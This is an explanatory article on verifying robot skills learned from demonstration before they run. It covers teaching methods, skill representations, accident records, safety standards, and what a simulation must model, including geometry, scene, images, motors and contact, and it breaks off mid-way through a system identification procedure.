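# Checking a taught robot skill before it runs: simulation, previews in the real workspace, and the limits of each

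## What does a robot learn from a demonstration, and what can be wrong with it?

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot a new skill by showing it examples instead of writing code. A skill here means any behaviour the robot can repeat, such as picking up a cup and pouring from it. Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, find the approach most compelling for tasks that a person can do but that are hard both to script and to express as a quantity to maximise. The teacher needs to know the task but not robotics, so a nurse or a machinist can teach the robot.

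A demonstration is only an example, and a robot can fit the example while learning something other than what the person meant. Often the person finds this out by watching the real arm move, but two kinds of check can come earlier. One uses a simulation, a computer model of the robot and the objects around it, where the skill can run without touching anything real. A digital twin is a simulation built to match one particular robot and workspace. The other check uses augmented reality (AR), which draws computer graphics over the user's view of the real world through a headset, tablet or projector. With AR, the operator (the person who teaches the skill, checks it and lets it run) can watch a virtual arm go through the motion above the real table. A preview is any such display of the motion a skill would produce, shown before the real robot moves.

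In an invented example, a teacher wants a robot arm with seven joints and a two-finger gripper to pick up a full cup of water, carry it over a fixture (a metal clamp bolted to the middle of the table) and pour the water into a bowl on the far side. She demonstrates this a handful of times and nothing goes wrong, but the skill the robot learns has four faults. The cup tilts on the way, the arm pours at one fixed spot wherever the bowl is, the elbow clips the fixture, and the cup slides down through the fingers. Even a careful teacher can produce these faults, depending on how she demonstrates the task and what the robot keeps from the demonstrations.

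### Ways of demonstrating

The teacher can guide the arm by hand, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. The motors cancel the arm's weight so that she can move it freely, and sensors in the joints record the angles and sometimes the torques. Because the robot's own body makes the movement, nobody has to translate a human motion into a robot one. Ravichandar and colleagues also list drawbacks. The result depends on the teacher's dexterity, the recordings often need smoothing, and the method suits arms far better than legged robots or robotic hands. It is the usual choice in assembly work, where *ATG-MoE* (2026) puts its share at 41% of reported methods.

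She can also teleoperate the robot, steering it from a distance with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a smaller copy of the arm. This takes more equipment and sometimes more practice, but it works for robots that nobody could move by hand. In *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a survey of robot learning for tasks in which force matters, teleoperation accounts for 36% of the works, more than any other method. One weakness, according to the survey, is that a joystick is an indirect interface, whereas guiding the arm by hand lets the robot record forces closer to those of the real task.

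The teacher can also do the task herself while a camera records her. This is the easiest method for her but the hardest for the software. Plain copying fails, according to *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), because a person looks different from a robot on camera and has a body that moves differently. In *Do as I Do*, Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the hand and the object in three dimensions from ordinary video, then search in a physics simulator for robot-hand commands that make the simulated object follow the same path. The search has to supply the forces and contact information that the reconstructed motion lacks.

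Even a good recording can fail when the robot replays it. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught three tasks on an electronics test board by hand guiding, by joystick and by hand gestures, giving 168 demonstrations in all. The robot replayed nearly all the recordings at least three times, each in the scene for which it was made, so it did not have to generalise. Hand-guided recordings succeeded in 88% of replays for picking up a peg, 83% for touching a probe to a measuring point and 58% for wrapping a cable. Joystick recordings did better on the peg (99%) and slightly worse on the other two tasks. Some recordings lacked a final step, while others failed because the grasp slipped or the probe was slightly out of line. Eight people and one robot are too few to settle which teaching method is best.

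### Forms of the learned skill

The simplest thing a robot can store is a trajectory, a list of joint positions over time. It may come from one demonstration or from several that the software has blended. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, recorded seven joint angles over time, fitted overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the points in the eight-dimensional space of angles and time, and used the clusters to compute one set of joint angles for each moment. The robot then runs this path open loop, meaning it follows a motion fixed in advance. Its motors still correct their own positions, but the calculation doesn't use the positions of the cup and the bowl. Ravichandar and colleagues point out that a skill driven by the clock takes no account of changes in its surroundings. The fixed path does make the skill easier to check, because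 every joint angle is available before the arm moves.

A keyframe model is looser. A keyframe is one of a short series of poses, each stored as a probability distribution, that together describe the motion. In the version that Akgun, Cakmak, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Keyframe-based Learning from Demonstration*, tested on scooping, pouring and placing, the robot reproduces the skill by following a smooth curve from one cluster of poses to the next. Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, in *ARC-LfD*, build their model in these steps:

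1. The software stretches and compresses the recordings in time until corresponding moments line up.
2. It groups the aligned points into successive clusters and fits a distribution to each.
3. It discards keyframes that hardly differ from their neighbours.
4. To run the skill, it draws one pose from each remaining distribution, and a motion planner (software that computes a path between two poses) connects them.

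Whether an operator can know this motion in advance depends on the last step. If the path goes through the centre of each cluster, as it did in the teaching experiment with joint angles, it is the same every time. If the software draws fresh poses, each run differs a little. The operator then has no definite motion to inspect until the poses are drawn, and can predict from it what the robot will do only if the robot executes that same draw.

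The third form is a policy, a learned rule a = π(o) that maps the robot's current observation o to its next action a. A policy runs closed loop, meaning that it computes each action from new sensor readings, which reflect how its earlier actions changed the scene. If somebody nudges the bowl, a good policy follows it. But a policy stores no path for an operator to inspect. To find out how the robot will move, someone has to produce a rollout, which is one run of the skill from start to finish, simulated or real, with observations fed to the policy throughout.

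The best-known policies today are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces them to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. When told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, a robot running RT-2 carried the can to her photograph, although she had never appeared in the robot data. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model of this type in November 2026.

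These models blur the line between open and closed loop. They output a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot typically runs the chunk open loop or averages overlapping chunks to reduce jitter, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains. New camera images come in between chunks. *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses a common recipe for producing one, called flow matching. During training the software takes a demonstrated chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

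A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. Given the images, the instruction and the robot's state, the network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time it starts from new noise and follows the predicted direction in four steps to produce a chunk, which is sixteen actions long in one of the test suites.

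So nobody can know the robot's motion beyond the current chunk of actions. Assuming a plausible rate of twenty commands a second, a chunk of sixteen actions lasts 0.8 seconds. Two draws of noise can also produce different chunks from the same camera image. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's recent actions instead of noise, but later chunks would still depend on how the scene looks by then.

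Randomness in a rule can be useful. Suppose half the demonstrations pass to the left of the clamp and half to the right. Ravichandar and colleagues warn that a rule with only one answer for each situation may produce the average path, which in this case runs into the clamp. A rule that samples from a distribution can pick one side.

### Two meanings of "taught correctly"

A teacher who says she has taught a skill correctly may mean that the robot learned what she intended, or that the learned behaviour will work in this workspace. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* with a person teaching a robot to assemble a chair. The person does not know whether the robot has learned how to insert a leg, or whether it will break a leg when it tries. The editing procedure of Luebbers and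 colleagues ends with the user looking at the updated skill to judge both whether the system has captured the intent and whether the robot is likely to carry the skill out successfully.

A robot can succeed at a task even if it has learned the wrong thing. An arm that has learned to pour at a fixed point, rather than into the bowl, will still fill the bowl as long as the bowl stands at that point. An arm that has learned everything its teacher meant can also fail, for example because a colleague has bolted a taller clamp to the table.

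They also call for different evidence. A computer with the right measurements can work out from the geometry whether the elbow will hit the clamp. But the teacher's intention isn't recorded in any file, so software can test for it only after somebody has written it down as a rule. If the rule is only "water ends up in the bowl", a skill that swings the cup over an open laptop on the way will pass.

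### How the four faults arise

Luebbers and colleagues use "keeping a cup upright" as their example of something that recorded robot poses do not adequately convey, and their system lets the teacher add it as an explicit rule. Although the teacher held the cup upright every time, her wrist angle varied by a few degrees between demonstrations, and by more if she practised with an empty cup, which cannot spill. The fitted distribution covers that whole spread, so the software can draw a pose from its edge. The planner then connects two nearly upright poses by whatever wrist rotation is convenient, which may tilt the cup further. A trained policy has the same weakness for a different reason. The training formula in *ScaleVLA* averages the squared error over all the action dimensions and time steps, after putting them on a common scale. It therefore gives an error in the wrist the same weight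 as an equal error in any other dimension, even though the wrist error is the one that spills the water.

The fixed pouring place comes from a coincidence in the data. Suppose the bowl is 16 cm across and stood 60 cm in front of the robot in every demonstration. "Pour 60 cm in front of the base" and "pour above the bowl" then fit the recordings equally well, and ten more demonstrations with the bowl in the same place would not show which one the teacher meant. Often the bowl is not in the data at all. Akgun and colleagues recorded only joint angles over time and gave each task a single goal position, which was reasonable because their study compared ways of teaching and was not meant to test generalisation. If someone moves the bowl 15 cm to the side, a skill learned from such data pours the water onto the table. A policy that uses camera images does receive a picture of the bowl, but if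 the bowl never moved during training, a policy that ignores it can fit the demonstrations as well as one that tracks it.

While watching the cup, the teacher can overlook the arm's elbow. Six numbers fix the gripper's position and orientation, but the arm has seven joints, so the elbow can move through a range of positions while the gripper stays still. Vanc and colleagues note that hand guiding requires awareness of the whole arm, and that a user can leave it in a configuration that completes the current movement but suits replay badly. If the system keeps only the gripper's poses, the software chooses the elbow position itself, possibly lower than in any demonstration.

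Teaching with keyframes can cause the same collision. In an experiment by Akgun and colleagues, 34 students with no background in robotics taught skills to a robot. In the keyframe condition, the robot recorded its arm configuration only when the teacher told it to. Teachers moved the arm around obstacles but commonly forgot to record the poses that would have made the robot do the same. Many noticed the omission only when they saw the robot hit something, and they added the missing poses in a second demonstration. Others may have accepted collisions as long as the arm reached the goal, since the researchers had not explicitly told them to avoid hitting things. On tasks with a physical goal, such as touching a point or inserting a block, 9 of the 34 taught a fully successful skill with keyframes, against 16 with continuous recordings.

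A grip can slip even when every pose is right. Two fingers that each press with force N on a surface with friction coefficient μ can hold a weight of at most 2μN. If μ is 0.3 and N is 5 newtons, the limit is 3 newtons. An empty 100-gram cup weighs about 1 newton and doesn't slip. With 300 grams of water in it, the cup weighs about 3.9 newtons and slips. If the arm accelerates upwards, the cup slips at a lower weight. A teacher who demonstrated with an empty cup, or steadied the full one with her free hand, would have seen no sign of the problem.

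The recording may not help either, because it typically doesn't include how hard the fingers press. Vanc and colleagues, for example, stored the robot's pose, the state of the gripper and camera images. Slipped grasps were among the typical failures in their replays, and they report that manipulation errors were more common than misunderstandings of the task. That ranking may not hold for skills that generalise, because a robot that only repeats a recording has little opportunity to misunderstand the task.

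## Why check a taught skill before the robot moves?

The teacher could find most of these faults by running the skill on the robot and watching what goes wrong. That may well be the easiest check when the cup is plastic, the water is cold and nobody is within reach of the arm. But the cup could hold a caustic cleaning fluid, and many arms are strong enough to bend a fixture or break a finger. In such cases, the first run may cause the damage the teacher wanted to avoid.

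A programmer can check a written robot program before it runs and correct a line that gives the arm the wrong pose or speed. A learned policy's behaviour comes instead from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can point to the one that keeps a cup upright. People therefore find it difficult to judge, before the robot acts, whether it has learned the task correctly. Diehl, Plopski and colleagues (2020) add in *Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning* that this difficulty makes people trust the robot less. A keyframe model, which stores a set of poses, is easier to inspect, but only at those poses.

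The teacher is also likely to be standing next to the arm. Hand guiding requires it, and someone programming with a teach pendant (a portable control unit) may also have to work within the robot's reach. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter that the US workplace-safety agency wrote for its inspectors, warns that a programming mistake can injure a programmer who is this close to the robot.

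Luebbers and colleagues hold that safe deployment requires someone to verify a skill after teaching it, and that the robot may then run the skill for as long as the workspace stays the same. If a colleague later bolts on a taller clamp, the skill is in effect unverified again.

### Accident records

The OSHA chapter cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, such as during installation, testing, initial programming and later adjustments. The finding is old (an OSHA guideline that refers to a 1986 safety standard already described such studies as recent), so the robots studied had little in common with a light modern arm running a learned skill.

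Newer American figures give firmer totals but less detail about what the injured person was doing. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and found 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance appears in the records of 24 cases. Of the 17 with details of the work, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. A preview of the robot's skill would probably not have saved these people. For traditional industrial robots, Layne advises respecting the guarded area and shutting the power off completely during non-routine work.

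*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in OSHA's Severe Injury Reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Most recorded injuries are milder. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,076 claims, about 85% of which involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Yearly claims fell by about half over the period.

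Suresh and colleagues classed 75.7% of the claims as involving collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a workspace. The reviewers worked from accounts of one to three sentences, and their category included assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, so the figure does not mean that modern force-limited arms caused three-quarters of the injuries.

These records are a poor guide to the danger of teaching robots. Layne gives no separate figure for teaching, and Suresh and colleagues did not include it among the robot features they coded (mobility, collaboration, cage and power). Without knowing how many hours people spent teaching robots, nobody can tell whether an hour of teaching is more dangerous than an hour of production.

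The example accident in OSHA's chapter that most resembles a first run happened during a programming sequence, when a robot moved unexpectedly and struck a worker, although the equipment was working as its builders had set it up. OSHA's possible causes include a worker who did not know what motions to expect, a position with poor visibility, and a pendant without an enabling device, which is a switch the person must hold for the robot to move. A check beforehand could have shown the worker what motion to expect. But one example is not enough to tell how often that would prevent an injury, and the case for prior checks rests more on reasoning about what can go wrong than on accident statistics.

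### What the rules ask

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot itself (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the complete application or robot cell, from design and commissioning to disposal (ISO, 2025).

The important provisions for teaching cover operating modes. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, part 1 provides for a mode selector that people can lock in each position and sets separate requirements for automatic operation, manual operation at reduced speed and manual operation at high speed. A table from IBF Solutions, a company that publishes guidance on machine safety, lists reduced speed as a mandatory safety function in part 2, with a limit of 250 millimetres per second. OSHA recommends the same limit during teaching. The enabling function triggers a protective stop if the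 person lets go of a switch. The table lists this function as conditional, meaning that only some applications need it.

Part 1 also has a clause on verification and validation, and an annex on ways to verify and validate the robot's design and risk reduction measures. Checking that an arm stops when it should does not show that a taught pour will end up in the bowl.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a 2006 directive. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use. It exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory.

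The regulation has several requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying degrees of autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include any hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate its planned actions, including "what it is going to do and why", to operators in a form they can understand. An AR preview could help meet that last requirement, although the regulation does not prescribe a particular display.

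### Where the rules fit learned skills badly

The regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports considerable debate about the term among AI practitioners and lawyers. A policy that keeps learning while it works seems to be a clear case. A skill that stays fixed after the teacher approves it is harder to classify, because it no longer changes by itself but may change when she adds a demonstration.

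Even under a broad definition, not every taught skill would need third-party assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that such assessment is compulsory for six categories of product, two of which involve machine learning. Those two cover only self-evolving systems that ensure a safety function. An ordinary pouring skill would seem to fall outside them, though if the same network also had to slow the arm whenever a hand came near, that part would seem to be covered.

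A robot's behaviour may also change after the manufacturer has finished its risk assessment. The manufacturer can foresee that customers will teach the robot to carry things, but not that one of them will teach it to carry acid over a metal clamp. ISO stresses that only an application can be validated as collaborative, not a robot alone. Someone who teaches the robot to carry a knife instead of a cup has changed the application, even though the arm and its force limits are the same.

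The European Union regulation addresses part of this problem. It requires preventing modifications to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including modifications that the machine or its operators make during a learning phase. Read narrowly, this stops a teacher from raising the speed limit or switching off a sensor. It could also be read to cover the learned skill itself, in which case someone has to check whether a newly taught motion is hazardous before the robot may use it, though the regulation does not specify how.

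"Defined task and movement space" raises a similar problem. An engineer can define the movement space as a box and have the controller stop the arm at its walls. The task is harder to define, because a motion can stay inside the box and still pour water on the table.

Rules for fixed programs also rely on repetition. OSHA's chapter calls a robot's movement predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. A skill that replays a stored path comes close to this, so a good run at reduced speed is useful evidence about the path of the next one. A policy may move differently on every run, so one good run is weaker evidence about the next. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 30 policies and reports that existing ones are still not very robust outside controlled tasks, partly because they are spatially imprecise and sensitive to physical variation.

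ISO 10218 deals with workplaces that exclude the public and where the operators are working adults, such as a workshop where a machinist teaches a robot. A nurse teaching a robot on a ward full of patients and visitors does not fit that description.

### Fences, force limits and the stop button

A sceptic could accept all this and still think it unnecessary to check a skill first. If the arm cannot hit hard, a fence keeps people away and somebody has a hand on the stop button, a bad skill leads only to a spilled cup and another demonstration.

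This objection has some force. A fence works whatever the robot has learned, whereas a check can pass a faulty skill, which is called a false approval. The regulation also requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about what remains. A skill looking right in a simulation is no reason to take down a fence. But each protective measure limits only some kinds of harm.

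Force limits reduce injuries from blunt contact by making the controller stop the arm or let it give way when the contact force gets too high. But injury also depends on the area over which the force acts. A rounded arm pressing on 25 square centimetres of skin with 50 newtons produces a pressure of 0.02 newtons per square millimetre. The same force through a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre produces 2,500 times that pressure. OSHA warns that even robots that can carry only 3 kilograms may work in very dangerous applications. A force limit also doesn't help much when the cup slips out of the fingers, because losing a weight of 4 newtons hardly changes the load on the arm. OSHA lists parts released by a gripper and exposure to chemicals and hot surfaces separately from collisions.

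A fence prevents the robot from touching anyone outside it, provided that people cannot easily get in. It does not protect the objects inside. The elbow can still strike the clamp, damaging the arm or knocking the clamp out of position so that the robot spoils later parts. Fumes from a spilled chemical can drift out through the mesh. A teacher who guides the arm by hand has to be inside the fence. OSHA notes that some safeguards may not be active in manual mode, which is why reduced speed and the enabling switch matter so much there.

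The emergency stop depends on a person recognising a wrong movement and pressing the button in time. If the teacher takes three-quarters of a second to do this, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels about 19 centimetres before it begins to brake. At one metre per second, it travels 75 centimetres. Moving slowly gives her more time, but a slow first run can hide a slip that occurs only when the arm accelerates.

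Stopping the robot may also come too late to undo the error. If the arm freezes halfway through a misplaced pour, the cup stays tilted and the liquid keeps running out. The European Union regulation requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them. The default reliability ratings in the IBF Solutions table are consistent with this backup role. They are performance level c for an emergency stop and the stricter level d for a protective stop, which a safeguard can trigger automatically.

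Skipping the check is reasonable when a robot pours cold water in a fenced cell, since building a detailed simulation could take more work than mopping the table. But if the cup holds acid, the gripper holds a blade, or an expensive part is on the table, a single faulty run can do serious harm even when every protective measure works as designed. In those cases, a check before the run is worth the effort if it can detect the fault that would cause the harm.

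## What must a simulation contain to test a taught skill?

A simulation can reveal a fault only if it includes whatever causes the fault. If the model omits the clamp in the elbow's path, the simulated run shows no collision. Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real scene, and it has several layers: the robot's geometry, the objects around it, the camera images, the response of the motors, and contact between surfaces. A simulation can be accurate in one layer and poor in another. Which layers matter depends on the fault and on whether the skill is a stored trajectory, a keyframe model or a policy.

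### Robot geometry and joints

The most basic layer of the simulation describes the length and shape of each of the arm's links and the axis and limits of each joint. The software uses the seven joint angles to compute where every link is, a calculation called forward kinematics. To check a stored trajectory, it repeats this calculation at closely spaced moments and tests whether any link hits another or any joint exceeds its limit. If the elbow moves at 250 millimetres per second and the software checks 100 times a second, the elbow travels 2.5 millimetres between checks. At ten checks a second, it would travel 25 millimetres, and the software could miss a collision with the corner of an obstacle.

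Joint angles can also reveal the tilted cup, because the gripper's orientation gives the cup's angle as long as the cup doesn't turn in the fingers. Somebody still has to set a limit on the tilt. Suppose the cup is 8 cm wide and 8 cm tall, and holds 300 grams of water, which fills it to about 2 cm below the rim. At a tilt of θ, the water on the low side rises by 4 tan θ centimetres relative to the middle, so it reaches the rim at about 27 degrees. If the arm also accelerates sideways at 2 metres per second squared, the water surface slopes by another 12 degrees or so, and the water can reach the rim at a tilt of only 15 degrees. This rough check doesn't require simulating the water, though it ignores waves.

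A keyframe model that draws fresh poses needs the same layer and many more runs, since its path varies.

### The surrounding scene

To catch the elbow hitting the clamp, the simulation needs the clamp at the right height and position relative to the robot's base. Checking a stored trajectory requires nothing else, because the software can check whether solid shapes overlap without computing forces or images. In *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation*, Narayanan, Ajith and colleagues (2026) used a digital twin largely this way before installing a sewing robot in a denim factory. They checked whether the arm could reach its stations with enough clearance, how long each cycle would take, and how operators would get in to load and unload parts.

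The simulated positions have to be accurate to within the clearance. In *DemoFoundry* (2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and corrects software) rebuilds recorded scenes in a simulator. It keeps a scene if every visible object's silhouette scores at least 0.80 against the real one in each camera view it checks. The score is the area the two silhouettes share divided by the total area they cover. A rectangular silhouette 16 cm wide can be 1.8 cm off to the side and still score 0.80. That may be accurate enough for producing training data, which is DemoFoundry's purpose, but it is too loose for checking a motion in which the elbow clears the clamp by a centimetre.

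Simplified shapes can also make a test misleading. Simulators often replace a detailed object with a few convex pieces, which have no hollows, because software can check convex shapes for overlap quickly. A single convex piece around a bowl closes the opening, so nothing can fall in. *KnowDemo* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) preserves such cavities in its collision shapes.

The scene layer can also reveal that the skill pours at a fixed place, but only if the teacher moves the simulated bowl from where it stood during the demonstrations.

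Scene models go out of date when people move things. *JARVIS* (2026) describes an agent that builds and tests circuit boards and rescans its workbench before every run to confirm where each object is. A teacher would also need to rescan before every run if a colleague might bolt on a taller clamp.

### Camera images

To test a camera-driven policy, the simulation has to render the image the robot's camera would take at every step. Otherwise, the teacher can't find out whether the policy follows the bowl when it moves. If the rendered lighting is wrong, the policy may miss the bowl for that reason alone, and the teacher may make a false rejection, discarding a skill that would have worked.

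One shortcut is to render the robot and the task objects and place them over a photograph of the workspace, as Gao and colleagues do. Their simulation includes a table that holds objects up and blocks the arm, but the table is not rendered because the policy receives the photographed one instead. This works with a fixed camera. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for building simulations from video, notes that pasted backgrounds do not support wrist-mounted cameras, which most general-purpose policies use.

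Some uses of a simulation do not need realistic images. In *CoEnv* (2026), a coding agent works out robot movements using exact object positions from the simulator, and any training images come from real cameras. Its simulation still has to match the real workcell's measurements.

### Motor and controller response

A robot arm lags, overshoots and sags under load, so its joints reach slightly different angles from those the skill commands. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, replayed a 33-second recording of a two-armed robot in a simulation they had fitted to it. The root-mean-square position error ranged from 0.006 to 0.035 radians, depending on the joint. For the first joint of the right arm it was 0.019 radians, which displaces a point 60 cm from the joint's axis by about 1.1 cm. That would exceed a planned clearance of 1 cm but not one of 5 cm.

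The type of command also matters. Jain and colleagues found joint position commands easier to simulate accurately than joint velocity commands, because velocity errors accumulate. A simulated arm that moves 1% too slowly ends a 60 cm movement 6 mm short, whereas a position command gives the arm a definite target at each step.

According to *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged robots, the simulator Isaac Gym sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default, and that value causes failure in MuJoCo, another widely used simulator.

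Fast skills and skills that pass close to objects need this layer. Policies need it too, because their next action depends on where the arm actually ended up. It also matters for the slipping cup, which has a mass of 400 grams when full. Every extra metre per second squared of upward acceleration adds 0.4 newtons to the load on the fingers, so a jerky controller could shake the cup loose even if the planned path looks gentle.

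### Contact

A simulation can show whether the cup stays in the fingers only if it models mass, friction and how far surfaces give way when pressed. Any skill that grips, pushes or inserts something depends on these properties, whether the skill is a stored trajectory or a policy.

Rigid contact models rest on two requirements, which *Unified Complementarity-Based Contact Modeling and Planning for Soft Robots* (2026) states plainly. The first concerns the gap φ between two surfaces and the force λ pressing them together:

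φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and φλ = 0.

The simulation needs two rules for contact. The first is that surfaces cannot overlap, can push but not pull, and exert force only when they touch. The second is Coulomb's law, |f| ≤ μλ, which limits the friction force f to the friction coefficient μ times the normal force λ. The cup slips if preventing it from sliding would take more friction than this limit allows, and otherwise it sticks.

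The formulas are short, but the software has to satisfy them at every contact at once. Each contact can be open, sticking or sliding, so ten contacts allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A simulator may take a thousand time steps per simulated second. The equations sometimes have several valid solutions. For a rigid table on four legs, they determine the total load but not each leg's share. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the solver, the routine that calculates the forces, selects among these solutions.

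Simulators also use approximations. Coulomb's friction limit has the shape of a cone, but simulators commonly replace the cone with a flat-sided pyramid to keep the equations linear, as *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments through Linear Complementarity* (2026) describes. A four-sided pyramid that fits inside the cone allows up to 29% less friction in some directions. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compared the main methods and found that some widely used approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

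Soft contact models let surfaces overlap slightly and treat the contact as a spring with a damper. In the simplest version,

λ = kδ + c(dδ/dt),

where δ is the depth of the overlap, k the stiffness and c the damping. This avoids the abrupt switch between contact and no contact, but softening can create movement of its own. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), the feet of a four-legged robot slid in MuJoCo while it was standing still. Raising one solver setting from 1 to 100 almost stopped the sliding, but gave the robot unrealistically good traction. A simulated cup could creep down through the fingers for the same reason, or stay put only because somebody had raised that setting.

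Even with perfect equations, a small error in a parameter can reverse the result. At the same grip force as before, the full cup needs a μ of about 0.39, so in the simulation it stays in the grip at a μ of 0.40 and falls at 0.38. A film of water on the cup could easily change the real coefficient by more than that. A simulation can also be wrong about how liquids move. Yang and colleagues model a kettle and the water in it as one rigid body, which leaves out the shift in balance as the water moves. Modelling the full cup this way would also leave out any spilling.

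Different physics engines, the programs that compute forces and motion, can also produce different results for the same scene. *RFW-W* (2026) dropped 2,257 simulated objects in four engines, using the same estimated physical properties and collision shapes in each. An object passed or failed based on how far it shifted, turned and sank into other surfaces. The result was the same in all four engines for 80.77% of the objects. MuJoCo and Genesis matched most often, on 94%. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because all four engines can share an error. The drop test also doesn't show how consistently the engines simulate held objects.

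Reaching for an object seems less sensitive to the physics engine than lifting it. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), a mug-grasping policy trained in one engine, PhysX, still grasped the handle well when run in another, Newton, without retraining. But the researchers standardised the lift that followed, so the test does not show whether the policy's own lift would have carried over.

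A teacher can check whether a result depends on the solver. SimuGuard, the tool in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), replays a recorded run exactly and then runs it again with one solver parameter changed. If the cup slips in only one of the two runs, she can't rely on either result to judge her skill.

### How PolaRiS builds a simulation from video

PolaRiS covers most of these layers for one particular workspace. Jain and colleagues describe the process as follows:

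1. The user places a printed calibration board in the scene and slowly films it for two to five minutes with an ordinary camera. A separate video covers the robot. Capturing a scene takes five to ten minutes in all.
2. Software works out where the camera was for each frame. The board, whose dimensions are known, fixes the scale and orientation.
3. A method called 2D Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a collection of flat, partly transparent discs, each with a position, orientation, size, colour and opacity. The software adjusts the discs until images rendered from them match the video frames. It can then render the scene from new viewpoints, including that of a moving wrist camera.
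4. The discs have no solid surface for the arm to hit, so the software renders depth from them, merges the depth images into a single volume and extracts a mesh, a surface made of small polygons. The mesh goes into the simulator Isaac Sim for the physics, while the discs continue to supply the images.
5. The software attaches the robot's discs to its links, so that they move with the joint angles. This has to be done only once for each robot.
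6. For each loose object, the user takes one or more photographs. A generative model called TRELLIS produces a complete three-dimensional object from them, including sides that no photograph shows.
7. The user arranges the parts in a graphical editor, usually in under five minutes, and defines what counts as success.

Reconstructing the environment typically takes no more than 30 minutes on one high-end graphics card. The whole process takes less than an hour, including less than 20 minutes of human work.

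The physics gets much less attention than the appearance. Contact settings are Isaac Sim's defaults, the arm's parameters come from its manufacturer, and the user may estimate each object's mass. Such a simulation could show the elbow hitting the clamp, or a camera-driven policy pouring beside a bowl that has moved. It would be poor evidence of whether a grip holds at a friction coefficient of μ = 0.39. The back of a generated object is also partly a guess, which matters if the fingers close on it.

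Jain and colleagues mixed real and simulated parts in the same run to test whether simulated images or simulated motion hurt performance more. In one test, the policy received real camera images while the real arm moved to the joint positions that the simulated arm had reached, and performance did not drop. In the other, the policy received simulated images while the real arm carried out the policy's actions and the simulated arm copied the real arm's positions. Performance fell by about 25% across three tasks.

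They conclude that images were the main source of error. The first test shows that the simulated arm moved realistically enough, but it did not test simulated contact, because real fingers were still holding real objects. In the second test, they judged success in the simulation, where simulated contact moved the objects, so some of the 25% may have come from that contact. All of these runs used a single policy.

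To reduce the problem with images, they briefly retrain each policy on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data comes from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes. Without this step, scores in the simulation were too loosely related to real performance to rank policies accurately. However, the policy the teacher checks is then slightly different from the one she trained, so she would have to use the retrained version on the robot or test whether the two behave alike.

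### Fitting the physics to recordings

System identification replaces default physics settings with values fitted to recordings of the real robot and objects. Yang and colleagues did this in detail for a robot with two seven-joint arms. For each joint, their model of the measured torque τ is

τ = τ_links + J·a + f_c·tanh(v/0.001) + f_v·v + b,

where v is the joint's speed and a its acceleration. The first term is the torque needed to hold and move the arm's links, which depends on their masses and how the mass is distributed. J is the inertia of the motor and gears, f_c and f_v describe friction, and b is a constant offset in the measurement. An arm has 98 such numbers, 70 of which describe the links. Yang and colleagues estimated them in three stages:

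1. Each joint moved back and forth at 20 constant speeds. Gravity produces the same torque at a given position in both directions, while friction reverses, so half the difference between the two torques gives the friction.
2. Each joint swung at five frequencies between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second. Faster swings need more acceleration, which helps separate the motor's inertia from that of the links.
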